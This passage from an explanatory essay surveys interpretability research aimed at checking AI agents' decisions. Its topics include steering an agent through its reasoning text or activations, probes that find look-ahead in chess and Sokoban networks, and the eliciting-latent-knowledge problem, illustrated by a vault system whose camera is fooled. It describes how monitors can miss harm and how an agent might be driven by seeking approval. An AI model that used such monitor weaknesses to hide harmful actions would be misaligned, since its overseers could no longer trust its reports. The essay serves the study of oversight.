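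Okcu and colleagues then tried to redirect the agent's choice by changing its reasoning text or its activations:

| Change | How often the agent switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence endorsing its second choice | 62.5% to 100%, depending on how strongly it preferred its first |
| Push activations in a direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
| Push activations the same distance in a random direction | 3.6% |
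| Replace all activations for up to 12 final tokens with those from another decision | 20.8% |

The activation edits failed even though a probe at the same place could read how firmly the agent had decided. The probe's readings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues say the agent may still use this information, since they tried only some of the possible edits. But a checker who can read a prediction from activations shouldn't assume that changing it there will change what the agent does.

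In this experiment, the written reasoning was a much better guide to the agent's choice than the activations were. This advantage may not last. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Networks that look ahead silently

Research on game-playing networks shows what can be found when an agent writes no reasoning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally searches through possible continuations, but the network can also choose a move directly from the position. They gave the network puzzles with one winning line and made a second version of each position with a small change, such as a missing piece. They then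 reran the network on the original position, replacing the activations for one square at a time with those from the changed position.

Copying most squares made little difference. But when Jenner and colleagues copied the square the player would move to on their next turn, after the opponent's reply, the network became much less likely to find the right first move. So the network was using information about a future move. They could also predict that move with a probe, and they found an attention head (a part of the network that passes information between squares) that carried information from it back to the first move.

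Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and the seventh seemed close to the limit. The squares that mattered also varied considerably between kinds of puzzle, so someone who tests only one kind could easily misjudge how far ahead the network looks in another.

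A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, where probes identified the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In one puzzle, cutting one connection that carried information back from the next move lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

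Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of the look-ahead. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. This is good evidence that caution contributed to the errors, but not that it was the only cause. On a general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so making a network less cautious will help even where it has no correct answer to recover.

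One of their results suggests a check that needs no probe. Leela's network has a second output, which predicts who will win from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, this output gave the player a better chance after the correct move than after the move the network chose. If an agent has separate outputs for predicting results and choosing actions, a checker can compare them and look into any action that the agent's own prediction rates below an alternative.

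Researchers have gone further with networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes to read a network's future actions from its activations, then edited those activations along the directions the probes found. Bush and colleagues decoded whole plans, showing how the agent expected itself and the boxes to move across the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how such a network builds its plan. It also reports that the network solves more puzzles when given extra time to process the first position, as one would expect if it were planning.

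### What an agent's own model leaves out

Researchers know what to look for in a board game because it has a small set of squares and moves. An agent's network may not represent the consequences that matter to an engineer. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four Sokoban agents and tried to predict what each would do over its next five actions. For MuZero, which plans with an explicit model of its actions' consequences, reading the plan raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. For two agents without such a model, reading the activations improved predictions moderately.

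They also marked a random empty square on the board and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it. The square had no effect on the reward. The activations of the two agents without explicit plans did not improve these predictions, probably because those agents had learned to ignore the mark. An agent whose training never penalised broken jobs might likewise have no prediction about the packaging job for a probe to find.

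An explicit model has a related weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predicted rewards with the true ones in three simple games. The predictions were accurate over one or two steps, but less accurate further ahead and for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the researchers removed the guidance that steers MuZero's search toward actions it already favours, planning with the model failed completely in two of the games.

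This makes sense, because MuZero learns from its own play, which includes few examples of the actions it avoids. But it also means that the model's predictions are least reliable for the rejected actions a checker might want to examine. He and colleagues tested only MuZero, but newer models for robots seem to have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues found that models trained mostly on successful movements often predicted success for failing ones.

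### When a reader reports what people believe

Even if a network contains the right prediction, training a probe to report it is harder than it looks. Suppose engineers label 1,000 folders as safe or unsafe to delete and train a probe to recover the labels from the agent's activations. They hope the probe will learn to report what the network predicts, but it could learn to report what the engineers would conclude instead.

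If the engineers are always right, both readers match every label. Suppose instead that the engineers mislabel 10 of the 1,000 folders because they missed a hidden job, while the network predicts the effects on all 1,000 correctly. The reader that reports the network's prediction then matches 990 labels and the reader that imitates the engineers matches all 1,000, so training favours the imitator. The two readers disagree only about those 10 folders, where the engineers most need help.

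Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen under different plans. A thief might steal the diamond but make the camera show it still in place. People who see only the camera footage would say that the diamond is safe, so a reader trained on their answers might give the same answer, even if the system's network had predicted the theft.

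The most practical reply is to replace people's judgements with known outcomes where possible. The engineer can plant hidden jobs in sandboxed servers, delete the folders, and label each folder by what breaks. A reader that imitates the engineers will fail on these cases. But a reader could still learn to report what someone with access to every log would conclude, and it would pass the test and then miss any harm that isn't logged.

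A causal test can help if it separates a prediction of harm from a prediction that people will object. Suppose copying some activations makes the agent stop deleting a folder. Those activations might encode "a job will break" or "the engineers will object", since either could stop an agent that wants approval. To tell which, the engineer running the test again needs cases where she knows the truth, here servers where deleting the folder would break a job but the engineers who might object would wrongly think it safe. Copying the activations should still stop the deletion on those servers if they encode the harm, but not if they encode the objection.

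Richens and colleagues suggest recovering a model from the agent's choices instead, which they argue could help when the agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. The method uses no human labels, so there is no trained reader that could learn to imitate people. But the checker has to describe every goal in terms of states the checker can recognise. If nobody has thought of the packaging job, none of the goals will mention it, and the recovered model will leave it out.

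Bengio and colleagues' proposed predictor is meant to avoid the problem by separating facts from people's claims during training. But nobody has shown that a network trained this way would distinguish the two when a claim is wrong and the training data contain no evidence of the mistake.
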